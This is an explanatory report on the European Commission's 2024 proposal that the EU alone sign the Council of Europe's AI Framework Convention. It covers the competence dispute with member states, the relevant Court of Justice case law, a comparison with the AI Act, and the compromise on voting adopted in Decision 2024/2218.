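# The European Commission's 2024 proposal that the EU sign the Council of Europe's AI convention

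## How the EU came to negotiate the Convention, 2022 to May 2024

On 26 June 2024, the European Commission, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), asked the governments of the EU's member states to let the EU sign the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence. The Commission wanted the EU to sign alone, arguing that only the EU had the power to join. Governments disputed or qualified this claim, leading to what MLex called a deadlock in *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock*. They approved the signature on 28 August 2024 after adding conditions to the text. The EU signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September and ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

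The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, it has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. All 27 EU member states also belong to it in their own right. It is responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights and drafts other treaties, some of which countries outside Europe have joined. Its governing body, the Committee of Ministers, consists of the foreign ministers of its member states. The similarly named Council of the EU ("the Council" from here on) is an EU institution in Brussels, where the governments of the 27 decide on laws and treaties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes those laws and usually negotiates those treaties.

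### How the EU makes treaties

The EU can join treaties in its own right, but only in fields where its member states have given it power. Only the EU may act in a field of exclusive competence, and member states may join a treaty there only if the EU empowers them. The EU and its member states may both act in a field of shared competence. Member states remain responsible for some matters, above all national security.

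The division of competence between the EU and its member states determines which of them can join a treaty. If the treaty falls wholly within the EU's exclusive competence, the EU joins without its member states, in an EU-only agreement. If part of it falls within the member states' competence, both join, in a mixed agreement. Where competence is shared, the Council can often choose between the two forms, so a finding of exclusive competence takes a political choice away from the governments. The EU can also acquire exclusive competence over a treaty through its own legislation. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives it that competence where joining "may affect common rules or alter their scope", and the Commission based its case on this clause in 2024.

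Article 218 TFEU sets out how the EU makes treaties. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them, names the negotiator and may issue instructions, called directives, on what to seek. Once negotiators have agreed a text, the Council decides whether the EU will sign. Signing shows an intention to join but does not yet bind the EU to the treaty's obligations. The EU's internal decision to be bound, called conclusion, comes later, and the EU then deposits its ratification.

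### What the Convention requires

The treaty, a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law ("the Convention" from here on), sets out broad principles. Parties must take measures to protect human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability wherever AI systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They must also assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights such systems violate, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each party chooses its own legal means and may adjust the measures to the severity and probability of the harm.

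Article 3 of the Convention, as printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), sets the treaty's scope. A party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other private actors, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do when it signs or ratifies.

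A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not apply to national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

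A Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, will monitor how the treaty is applied. It will discuss problems, make recommendations on how to interpret the text, and consider amendments. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the Convention's entry into force. Only parties have a seat, so an EU member state that does not join the Convention will not have its own, which mattered to several governments in the summer of 2024.

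### The mandate of November 2022

The Council of Europe began preparing an instrument on AI in 2019 through an ad hoc committee, which delivered a list of possible elements in December 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022. At its first meeting, in April, it unanimously recommended that the instrument be legally binding and open to non-members (Council of Europe, 2022). On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told it to proceed quickly, and its chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, circulated a first text, the "zero draft". The Committee on Artificial Intelligence had until 15 November 2023 to finish a full draft.

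The timing was bad for the Commission because the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. If the treaty had been finished first, it could have committed 27 countries to rules that the Act then contradicted. On 18 August 2022 the Commission sent the Council its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). The Commission asked to negotiate the whole convention for the EU, and already invoked Article 3(2) because of a "very significant overlap" between the zero draft and the proposed Act.

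In August 2022 the Commission was evidently planning for a treaty that included member states, a different outcome from the one it sought two years later. The same document called for a disconnection clause, a standard device that lets member states apply EU law among themselves when they are parties to a wider treaty, and referred to "the EU Member States that become Parties to the convention". This does not strictly contradict exclusive EU competence, since the EU can empower its members to join.

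The Council had not yet answered when the committee met in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September, where the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the treaty with the AI Act. According to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), this effectively barred EU member states from negotiating individually until the Commission had its mandate, and the session planned for November slipped to January 2023. In October, civil society observers protested in a joint statement, which AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based advocacy group, published as *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. They said they were "surprised and disappointed". They accepted the need for coordination but saw no reason to stop work, especially for the many Council of Europe members outside the EU, which the AI Act would not cover.

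Meanwhile, the member states' governments were rewriting the Commission's draft mandate. On 7 October, the Czech government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated two versions in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Both limited the Commission to matters of exclusive EU competence, which the Commission's own draft had not done. They differed on national security, which the convention's zero draft covered. Option A affirmed that national security was the sole responsibility of each member state and included a provision in case the talks fell partly within national competence. Option B omitted both passages and instead required the EU to press for a convention with the same scope as the AI Act, which would keep national security out of the treaty.

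The Council of the EU adopted the mandate on 21 November 2022. Its *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) follows Option A on both points. Article 1 authorises the Commission to negotiate "as regards matters falling within the exclusive competence of the Union". Article 2 requires the Commission and the member states to cooperate closely "to the extent that" the subject falls partly within national competence. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the decision, the Council accepted that the treaty largely overlapped with the proposed AI Act and might affect EU rules. It also stated that the mandate did not affect any later decision by a member state to sign or ratify the treaty in its own right.

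The mandate settled who would negotiate for the EU on matters of exclusive competence, but not which matters those were. A government could read it as confirmation that part of the treaty was national business. The Commission disagreed in a statement of 16 November, made before the vote and attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Its main point was that, judging by the zero draft, "the entire convention may fall within exclusive Union competence". It called the mandate's limit to exclusive competence "legally incorrect". It also objected to naming Article 114 TFEU, the EU's power to harmonise the single market, as the legal basis, because nobody could know the right basis before the treaty had a text.

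The limit in Article 1 restricted the Commission only if it was wrong about that. In that case it had no authority over the rest of the Convention, and the member states would have to negotiate that part themselves. The wording left the question open in 2022, and the disagreement that surfaced in June 2024 was by then about nineteen months old.

### The EU in the committee

The 46 member states of the Council of Europe held the voting rights in the committee. In its note on the September 2022 session, the International Chamber of Commerce, which attended on behalf of business, listed the EU among international organisations such as UNESCO and the OECD, and listed the observer states separately (ICC, 2022). On paper, then, the Commission had no vote, although the governments of the EU's 27 member states did.

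*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on seven interviews with participants and experts, reports that in practice the Commission negotiated for all the EU's member states and tightly managed their coordination. It appealed to the duty of sincere cooperation, the obligation in the EU treaties that the EU and its members assist each other. The mandate supported this appeal, since the Council had written that member states present at the talks should support the EU's negotiator. The Czech draft of October 2022 also shows how governments wanted to control the Commission in return. A Council working party would meet before each session to give guidance, and the Commission would report back in writing afterwards.

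The European Commission's draft directives, set out in its *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), list 24 aims. Compatibility with the AI Act appears twice, as a general objective and as a test for the treaty's individual provisions. The Commission also wanted a risk-based approach covering both public and private bodies, freedom for parties to protect rights more strongly than the treaty required, and a clause allowing the EU to join.

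Keeping the Convention consistent with the AI Act, which was still in draft, depended partly on timing. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, and that serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. One of his sources for this was a Commission representative, so it is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), by June 2023 the committee had cancelled the September session meant to endorse the final text, and the treaty's timetable had come into line with the AI Act's.

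The EU could be flexible on the treaty's substance because the AI Act would bind its member states whatever the treaty contained. The Commission and governments including those of Germany, France and Spain therefore preferred a looser text that many countries would join to a strict one that few would. They did resist the United States over private companies. The United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, would accept binding rules only for the public sector and proposed that each party could opt in to covering companies. The Commission wanted companies covered by default, with a right to opt out. Hoxtell counts the result as a win for the opt-in model, which is correct for the Convention's detailed obligations. But Article 3 requires every party to address private actors and to declare how it will do so, and the Commission had demanded the declaration.

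The EU did better on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from the Council to agree. Its position had been unclear while the member states were fighting over a national security exemption in the AI Act. Once they had secured it, the Commission insisted on the same exemption in Strasbourg, and the United States gave way. The exemption probably also helped the Commission's later legal case. A treaty with binding duties on national security, the field that member states guard most closely, would have been much harder to present as a matter for the EU alone.

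Hoxtell's interviewees recalled friction between the EU and both the committee and other governments, chiefly over the delays. Civil society groups had already objected in an October 2022 statement that the AI Act regulated a market, whereas the treaty was supposed to protect fundamental rights, and that aligning the two would diminish the Council of Europe's role. When the United States and the United Kingdom pressed for drafting behind closed doors, the Commission at first preferred to keep civil society in the room, but it relented after some EU governments sided with the US and UK.

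The committee approved the text at its tenth plenary, held from 11 to 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May. Eleven non-member states had helped to draft it alongside the Council of Europe's 46 members and the EU, Leblanc reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* for the news service Agence Europe. The ministers invited all of these states and the EU to consider signing the treaty when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Each of the 27 EU member states was therefore invited in its own right.

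## The Commission's proposal of June 2024 and its case for exclusive competence

On 26 June 2024, the European Commission sent the Council a proposal, COM(2024) 264, containing a draft decision of two articles. The first approved the EU's signature of the Convention, subject to its later conclusion, and the second left a blank for the date of entry into force. A recital, rather than either article, stated that the EU had exclusive competence and that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention". Unless the Council changed the recital, a government that voted for the decision would also be endorsing that claim.

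The draft's procedural legal basis was Article 218(5) TFEU, which covers signing, and its substantive legal basis was Article 114, the single-market power. Under these articles the Council decides by qualified majority (at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population), so no single government could block the signature.

The Commission intended to implement the Convention in the EU exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU had completed the Act earlier in June, but the Act did not enter into force until 1 August. The Commission held no specific consultation on the proposal. Its explanatory memorandum described the Conference of the Parties but not how the EU would vote there or what part the member states would play.

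### The argument from overlap

The argument relies on two articles of the TFEU with nearly the same wording. Article 216(1) determines whether the EU may join a treaty at all, and one of its grounds is that the treaty "is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope", where "common rules" means EU legislation. Article 3(2) determines whether the EU alone may join. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has long held that a treaty may affect common rules when it falls within an area that they already cover to a large extent.

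The Commission then compared the Convention with the AI Act. It argued that they have the same personal scope (whose conduct they cover), because both apply in principle to public and private actors, and the same material scope (which activities they cover), because both exclude national security, defence and research. It also pointed to their shared definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD, and to shared themes such as risk assessment, transparency, record-keeping and oversight. The Commission concluded that, because the Convention's scope "coincides" with that of the AI Act, joining the Convention may affect the Act, so only the EU may join.

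Under the Court's case law, a treaty can "affect" EU law even if it is as consistent with that law as the Convention is. The rule dates from a 1971 judgment on a European road transport agreement, and it prevents member states from making separate international commitments in a field where the EU has legislated. If the 27 member states were parties to the Convention in their own right, for example, some might support an interpretation or amendment that the EU could not reconcile with a later revision of the AI Act. Those states would then have conflicting obligations to the other parties and to the EU.

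### The broadcasters' treaty

The first ruling that the Commission cited on this point, the CJEU's *European Commission v Council of European Union* (Case C-114/12, 2014), also concerned a planned Council of Europe convention. The case dealt with broadcasters' "neighbouring rights", which are rights in the broadcasts themselves, separate from the copyright in the programmes. Woods and Peers (2014) traced the complexity of the rules in this field partly to the traditionally national character of broadcasting markets.

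In December 2011 the Council and the member states' governments had decided that the Commission would negotiate on matters within the EU's competence on which the EU already had rules, and that the government chairing the Council would negotiate on matters within national competence. The Commission, supported by the European Parliament, asked the Court to annul this decision. The Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom supported the Council.

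The Court first defined the area to examine as the protection of broadcasters' neighbouring rights, because that was the subject of the planned treaty. It assessed all the relevant EU directives together, because it considered it artificial to distinguish between rules contained in one law and rules spread across several.

It then went through the treaty's likely contents. The two sides agreed that EU rules already covered most of them, including the rights to record, reproduce and distribute broadcasts. They disagreed about four items:

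- **Retransmission.** EU law gave broadcasters control over wireless rebroadcasting only. Poland and the United Kingdom argued that the treaty might add retransmission by cable or over the internet. The Court replied that EU law had set a precise limit, so a treaty that went beyond it would alter the scope of the EU rule.
- **Signals before broadcast.** EU law did not protect these signals as such. The Court found that the treaty might protect them by widening the term "broadcasts", which would again change the scope of EU rules.
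- **Showing broadcasts in public.** Governments suggested that the treaty might extend broadcasters' rights to places that charge no entrance fee. The Court found no evidence of such a plan.
- **Enforcement.** Governments also suggested that the treaty might require criminal penalties. The Court again found no evidence.

The Court concluded that EU rules covered the area to a large extent and annulled the decision. It also said that the treaty and the EU rules need not "coincide fully".

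This precedent considerably strengthens the Commission's case. A government cannot defeat a claim of exclusive competence merely by finding something in the Convention that the AI Act lacks, because adding a duty where EU legislators deliberately imposed none can alter the scope of EU law. The AI Act places few or no duties on most low-risk systems, and it generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. On the Court's reasoning, a treaty that required such restrictions would affect the Act much as a right over cable retransmission would have affected the broadcasting rules.

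But the CJEU also held that exclusive competence must follow from a "specific analysis" of the treaty and the EU law in force, and that whoever asserts it must provide the evidence. In 2014 the judges had only preparatory papers. The Commission had a finished convention in June 2024, yet it compared the two texts by theme rather than article by article.

Exclusive competence also has an exception for minimum standards. In an earlier opinion, which the judges distinguished in the broadcasting case, the Court had found no exclusive competence where both the treaty and the EU law set only minimum requirements. A state can then meet both by following the stricter one. Article 22 of the Convention lets parties give wider protection, and the Commission itself called the treaty a "common minimum standard". The Commission answered by describing the AI Act as full harmonisation, which generally leaves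 states no freedom to be stricter. That answer works less well where the Commission has to rely on other EU laws, since some of them, such as the two main directives against discrimination, do set minimum standards.

Some scholars thought the 2014 test too generous to the EU from the start. Ramalho (2014), in *It takes one to tango*, objected that the "mere possibility" of an impact on EU law was now enough to exclude member states. The judgment partly supports her objection. The Court gave weight to one possible way of protecting signals, which favoured the Commission, and dismissed others as hypothetical. Its reason was that the preparatory papers mentioned only the first. With the AI Convention, the text is settled, and the uncertainty is about how the Conference of the Parties will interpret it.

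### The Istanbul Convention as a contrast

The EU joined the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women, known as the Istanbul Convention, in 2023 alongside most of its member states rather than alone. The CJEU had treated it as a mixed agreement in *Opinion 1/19* (2021), which the European Parliament had requested. The convention's 81 articles deal with subjects ranging from criminal offences and police investigations to shelters, teaching materials and residence permits, and EU legislation covered only parts of this.

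According to *The Treaties do not prohibit the Council from waiting* (2021), the CJEU's press release on the opinion, the Commission had proposed a wider signature but could not win enough support in the Council. The Council limited the signature to matters it considered to be within exclusive EU competence, chiefly judicial cooperation in criminal matters and asylum. The EU signed on that basis in 2017, and the member states remained free to join for the remaining matters.

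The contrast is weaker evidence against the Commission than it looks, because all the participants in the case already agreed that the Istanbul Convention would be a mixed agreement, so the Court did not have to decide whether EU law largely covered it. Also, no single EU law dealt with most of that treaty's subject, as the AI Act does for the AI convention. The case does show that the EU can join some parts of a Council of Europe human rights treaty while its member states join others. The Commission did not mention this option in June 2024.

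The CJEU also confirmed that the Council may decide, by the required majority, that the EU will exercise a shared competence alone. The Commission could have asked the governments to make that choice for the AI Convention, but it would have had to persuade them that an EU-only agreement was good policy, and the choice could not have covered matters within the member states' exclusive competence. Instead, the Commission claimed exclusive competence for the EU and so presented an EU-only agreement as legally required.

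### Why the proposal rested on Article 114 alone

The EU adopted the AI Act under two articles of the TFEU, Article 114 on the single market and Article 16 on data protection. In the proposal, the European Commission wrote that the Act rested "primarily" on Article 114, and it used only that article for the Convention. It relied on the settled rule that when a measure has one main purpose or component and the others are incidental, the EU must base it on the article that fits the main one.

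Leaving out Article 16 is fairly easy to defend. The AI Act needed it for a few rules on personal data, chiefly restrictions on how police may use biometric systems such as facial recognition, and the Convention has no equivalent rules. Only one of the nineteen articles setting out the Convention's principles and obligations deals with privacy, and it largely refers back to existing law. The Court required a separate legal basis for just three articles on asylum in Opinion 1/19, but those articles formed their own chapter and imposed specific duties that could force parties to change their laws.

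Article 114 is harder to justify. The Commission itself says the legal basis depends on a treaty's objective and content, and Article 1 of the Convention sets the aim of keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stoyanova (2025) stresses in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty falls under the Council of Europe's human rights mandate and, unlike the AI Act, is not a product safety regime. The Commission reached Article 114 indirectly, arguing that the Convention and the Act had aligned aims and the same scope, so the Act's main legal basis would serve for both.

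The Commission's claim that the convention overlaps with the AI Act has some merit, since the Act also has the declared aim of protecting fundamental rights. The Commission also had few alternatives. In 1996 the Court ruled that the EU's predecessor had no general power to conclude human rights treaties, so the Commission had to find a power in a specific policy field. But this means that both the legal basis and the case for exclusive competence depend on the claimed overlap.

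### How closely the two texts match

The table compares the Convention with the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Subject | Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Parties must apply the treaty to any AI activity of theirs that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Applies to public bodies that supply or use AI systems, with most duties limited to high-risk systems |
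| Private actors | Parties must address the risks but may choose the means | Binds suppliers and professional users directly |
| Defence | Outside the treaty | Excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes |
| National security | Exempt, on the understanding that conduct respects human rights law and democratic institutions | Excludes systems used exclusively for national security, with no such condition |
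| Research | Exempts systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Exempts work before release, except testing in real-world conditions, and systems built solely for scientific research |
| Remedies | Accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, with enough information to contest a decision | A complaint to a regulator, and an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems |
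| Democratic processes | Measures to protect institutions, judicial independence and public debate | High-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes or to assist courts |

Whether the Convention matched the AI Act on private actors depended on how the EU chose to apply it to them, which it had yet to decide. A party that opted for "other appropriate measures" for companies could end up with rules quite unlike the Act's. The Commission therefore wanted the EU to declare, when it concluded the Convention, that it would apply the treaty's full obligations to companies through the Act. Even so, the Convention covers a system's whole lifecycle, whereas the Commission described the Act more narrowly, as covering placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them.

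The AI Act and the Convention have similar but not identical research exemptions. A laboratory that builds an AI system purely for science and puts it to use falls outside the AI Act, but the Convention's exemption ends once a system is available for use. The Convention's duties could therefore apply to the laboratory's system if it threatened someone's rights.

The Convention exempts activities "related to" the protection of national security, while the AI Act excludes only systems that serve it exclusively, so a system with both police and intelligence uses may be exempt under the treaty and still subject to the Act. But only the Convention assumes that the exempt activities are conducted lawfully. The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) repeats that national security is the sole responsibility of each member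 state, so if the EU joins alone, the party to the treaty will not control the intelligence services whose conduct the treaty assumes to be lawful. This does not prove that part of the Convention falls within national competence, because the clause frees parties from applying the treaty to these activities, and states have human rights obligations under other treaties anyway. But the differences between the two texts are hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that their scopes coincide "including" in this exemption.

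The larger gaps are in remedies and democratic processes. Under the AI Act, a person can complain to a regulator but has no general right to compensation or a court ruling when an AI system violates human rights. Article 5 of the Convention mentions the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice, which depend mostly on national constitutions and courts. Digital literacy is a smaller gap. The Commission listed it as already covered by the AI Act, but the Act's duty concerned the staff of organisations that supply or use AI, while the Convention encourages literacy among "all segments of the population". In education, the EU may only support its member states.

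Other EU laws fill some of these gaps, and under the broadcasting judgment the Commission may count them. The General Data Protection Regulation covers much of the Convention's article on privacy and gives people a right to compensation when someone misuses their data. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and a regulation on political advertising protect parts of public debate. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) also lists laws against discrimination and on liability for defective products. Alongside such laws, the 2024 proposal had listed strategies, a declaration on digital rights and a code of practice on disinformation, but these count for little as "common rules" because they are not legislation. Even with the longer list, national law largely governs the organisation of courts and elections, and most remedies against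 public authorities.

Academic comparisons of the two texts also describe a partial match. Parona, in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, finds "numerous convergences and certain undeniable divergences". Stoyanova points out that the treaty governs the conduct of states while the Act regulates companies directly, although she does not think the treaty's more abstract wording makes its duties weaker. Both discuss how the texts relate rather than who may join, so their work bears more on the Commission's premise than on its conclusion. Verfassungsblog's *Of Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights Charters* (2024) notes that the Convention has provisions tailored to let the EU take part. These provisions show that the EU may join, but not that it must join alone. Article 27(2) requires parties "which are members of the European Union" to apply EU rules among themselves,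 which makes sense only if member states can be parties.

"Coincides" was therefore an overstatement, and the Commission did not need it, since the Court asks only whether EU law covers the area to a large extent. The Commission has a good case under that test if the area is the regulation of AI systems, but a weaker one if it is the protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI, because national courts and constitutions provide so much of that protection. A government could support the second definition by citing the broadcasting case, in which the Court took the subject of the planned treaty as the area. The Commission could reply that the Convention deals with human rights only where AI systems are involved, and that the EU has regulated those systems in detail. That reply is probably the stronger argument, but the Commission did not make it in June 2024. By 2025, after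 the Council had reworded the recital on competence, the Commission was claiming only that the two texts "coincide to a large extent".

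## How the member states responded and changed the text, July and August 2024

The Commission made its proposal ten weeks before the Convention opened for signature in Vilnius, and the summer break took up much of that time. By 8 July the Commission and the governments disagreed about who had the power to sign. MLex described "stark legal and political divisions" and reported that most member states did not expect the EU to be ready to sign alongside the United States and other countries in early September.

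The voting rules gave both sides a reason to compromise. The Commission needed a qualified majority in the Council to get its draft adopted, and under Article 293 TFEU the governments could change the draft only by unanimity or with the Commission's consent. If they failed to agree, the EU would miss the ceremony opening the first binding treaty on AI for signature, a month after its own AI Act had entered into force.

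### From deadlock to a vote

The deadlock eased within about two weeks. The parliamentary register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee 24 July 2024* (2024) lists a Council paper of 19 July already headed "Preparation for the adoption". On 24 July the member states' deputy ambassadors to the EU, who prepare Council decisions on subjects such as telecommunications, prepared the decision for adoption and agreed to vote in writing "on a Presidency revised compromise text", according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024). Hungary had taken over the presidency on 1 July. The record does not identify the objections or who raised them, but the decision was listed for discussion, while a declaration from an AI summit in India passed without debate the same day.

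The secretariat of the Council of the European Union opened the vote on 26 August. Its notice, *Schriftliches Verfahren zur Annahme des Beschlusses des Rates über die Unterzeichnung* (2024, in German), set a deadline of noon on 28 August. That day, the secretariat moved the deadline to 14:00 in a revised notice, *Written procedure to adopt the Council Decision on the signing* (2024), and later to 18:00. It gave no reason for the second extension, which is time-stamped 17:07 in Brussels, just over three hours after the 14:00 deadline.

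Voting closed at 20:02, with 24 governments in favour and 3 abstaining, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), which does not name the three. The Council's monthly summaries of its acts may not identify them either, since its *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2025) for October 2024 lists written votes without recording how any government voted. Portugal and France attached statements to the result, but neither shows how its government voted.

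Three abstentions could not have blocked the decision, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four member states, whatever their size. Under EU rules, abstentions do not prevent unanimity either. Because no government voted against the decision, the governments had the unanimity they needed to amend the draft even if the Commission had objected.

### What the Council changed

The European Commission's draft decision, *Proposition de décision du Conseil relative à la signature* (2024), had five recitals and two articles. It reached both chambers of the French parliament on 4 July, without any indication of the French government's own view. The text that went to the vote, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), had nine recitals and three articles, and became Decision (EU) 2024/2218.

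| Subject | Commission's draft, June 2024 | Decision 2024/2218 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with EU law | The Convention's scope "coincides" with the AI Act and other relevant EU law | Its scope and substantive provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the Act, which other named EU laws complement |
| Who may join | Only the EU | Only the EU, unless it fails to obtain 27 votes and then empowers its member states |
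| National security | No recital | The Commission should not discuss it or take positions on it in the Conference of the Parties |
| Votes in the Conference | No recital | The EU will seek 27 |
| EU delegation | No recital | The Commission will invite one representative of each member state |
| Later treaties and amendments | No recital | Competence to be assessed case by case |
| Act of signing | A recital says that it is for the Commission to ensure the signing | A recital and an article say that the Commission is to ensure it |

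The new wording on overlap probably made the decision easier to defend in court, because it is closer to the Court of Justice's own test, although it looks like a concession by the Commission. The Council also expanded the recital's comparison of the two texts, which had covered only their scope, to include their substantive provisions. The final recital still concludes that the EU has exclusive competence and should join alone.

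The same recital lists the laws that complement the AI Act: two anti-discrimination directives, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, the regulation on political advertising and the 1985 directive on defective products. The Council left out the strategies and declarations that the Commission had cited alongside such laws in its explanatory memorandum, which strengthened the claim.

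The Council also toned down the Commission's description of the AI Act. The draft had described the Act as based mainly on Article 114 TFEU and as fully harmonising the rules on AI systems. The final text names both of the Act's legal bases, Articles 16 and 114, and describes the Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation". This slightly weakens the Commission's answer to the argument about minimum standards. The Council still kept Article 114 as the only substantive legal basis for the signature.

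#### National security and later treaties

Because national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, the Council added that in the Conference of the Parties the Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on AI activities related to national security. The Commission's draft had not mentioned this restriction.

This protects governments from Commission commitments about their intelligence services. But if another party proposed a recommendation on how to interpret the Convention's security exemption, the EU's representative would have to stay silent, and the member states would have no seats of their own from which to respond. Their representatives could attend as part of the EU delegation, but the decision provides only that they will "accompany" the Commission and gives them no right to speak for their own governments.

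The recital on later agreements limits the decision's value as a precedent. The EU is to assess the division of competence afresh for any amendment to the Convention and for any future treaty, on AI or another subject, drawn up in the Council of Europe or elsewhere. A protocol on the use of AI in courts, for example, would not automatically fall to the EU alone just because the Convention did. The Council added that it was "of the utmost importance" for the EU and its member states to keep a direct and active role in such forums.

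#### How binding the changes are

Nearly all the new conditions are in recitals. A recital explains a legal act and helps a court interpret it, but does not itself create an obligation, and several of these recitals say only what the Commission "should" do. The governments can invoke the duty of sincere cooperation if the Commission ignores these recitals, but a case based on a recital alone would be hard to win. The statement that the EU has exclusive competence is also in a recital. If someone challenged it, the Court would decide from the TFEU and the texts of the Convention and EU law, whatever the Council had agreed.

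The exception is Article 2, which provides that the Commission "shall ensure the signing of the Convention". A recital in the Commission's draft had already said that this was the Commission's task, so the two institutions agreed on who would arrange the signature. The Commission still objected, in a statement that the Council of the European Union attached to the result of the vote. It cited Case C-551/21, decided on 9 April 2024. The Council had authorised its own president to choose who would sign a fisheries agreement with Gabon, and the Court annulled that provision because representing the EU abroad, including by signing treaties, is generally the Commission's task.

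The Commission concluded from this judgment that the Council may not "lay down provisions" on how the Commission signs agreements outside foreign and security policy. This claim was broader than the Commission needed here. Article 2 does not choose a signatory or give the Council's president a role, so it does not remove the function that the Court protected in April. The Commission was probably guarding against a precedent, since an institution that can order it to sign might later try to tell it how to do so.

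### The compromise on votes

If each party to the Convention has one vote, an EU that joins alone will have one vote instead of the 27 its member states could have had. The Convention leaves voting to the Conference's rules of procedure, so the governments had to decide whether to give up their seats without knowing how many votes the EU would receive.

Under recital 6 of the decision, the EU will aim to obtain 27 votes, one for each member state, while the parties negotiate the rules of procedure. If it succeeds, the Commission will cast them for the EU after "enhanced coordination" with the governments. If it fails "despite its best efforts", the Commission should propose that the EU empower the member states to join the Convention alongside it.

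Asking for 27 votes as a sole party is unusual. Under the United Nations climate convention and many other treaties, the EU may cast as many votes as it has member states that are parties. Under that formula, the EU would have no votes to cast for its members if none of them had joined. Other parties to the AI Convention may well ask why a single party should outvote many of them together. Any one of them could refuse, because the Conference must adopt its rules by consensus. Once the EU is a party, it could also refuse rules that gave it fewer votes, but the Conference would then have no agreed procedure.

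The governments also secured a say over how the EU would use its votes. Under Article 218(9) TFEU, the Council decides the EU's position, on a proposal from the Commission, whenever a treaty body is to adopt acts with legal effects. The recital states that the rules of procedure are such an act. It also calls for the Council's involvement in any position "whatever its nature", which would include positions on non-binding recommendations that influence how parties read the Convention. The Commission would speak for the EU in Strasbourg, but would first have to go through the governments on most questions of substance.

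#### What joining under the fallback would mean

Under recital 6, the fallback would let the member states join the Convention with the EU's permission, given under Article 2(1) TFEU, and they would have to do so "with full respect for the exclusive competence of the Union". This differs from the usual mixed agreement, which member states join because part of the treaty falls within their own powers. Each government would have a seat and a vote, but would have to use them to support a common EU position.

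The fallback would not guarantee 27 votes either, because member states would be allowed to join but not obliged to. Each state that joined would first have to ratify the convention itself, often with a vote in parliament, and some might take years. The EU side would gain votes as those ratifications were completed.

#### Why the Council could not simply empower the member states

The Council could have avoided the uncertainty by adding an article that let member states join if the EU did not obtain its votes. Instead, it asked the Commission for a future proposal because of Case C-24/20, which the Court decided in November 2022.

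That case concerned the Geneva Act of the Lisbon Agreement, a treaty that protects product names linked to a place, such as the names of regional cheeses. The treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence, and the Commission had proposed that the EU join it alone. The Council added a provision allowing any interested member state to join as well. One of its reasons, as in 2024, was that it wanted the EU to have votes in the treaty's assembly, where the EU's votes depended on how many of its members were parties. The Commission sued, and the Court annulled the provision.

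The Court held that empowering member states to join such a treaty is a separate political choice, which the Council may not make without a proposal from the Commission. The Council's power to amend proposals did not allow it to make that choice, because amendments may not change a proposal's subject or defeat its purpose. So although the governments had the unanimity needed to amend the draft in August 2024, an article empowering them to join the AI Convention would have been open to the same objection.

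The judgment does not oblige the Commission to make the proposal. Under Article 241 TFEU the Council may ask for one, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. The second step of the compromise therefore depends on the Commission, which had argued from the start for the EU to join alone.

### The statements of Portugal, France and the Commission

Portugal was the only government to contest the decision's legal basis in a formal statement. It welcomed the Convention and the AI Act but argued that the treaty dealt with matters of shared competence that Article 3(2) TFEU did not cover, particularly those that the AI Act excludes. Its main example was national security. The decision says that the Convention excludes security activities from its scope, but Portugal replied that this exclusion is not total, because states must still conduct such activities in line with international law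 and with respect for democratic institutions.

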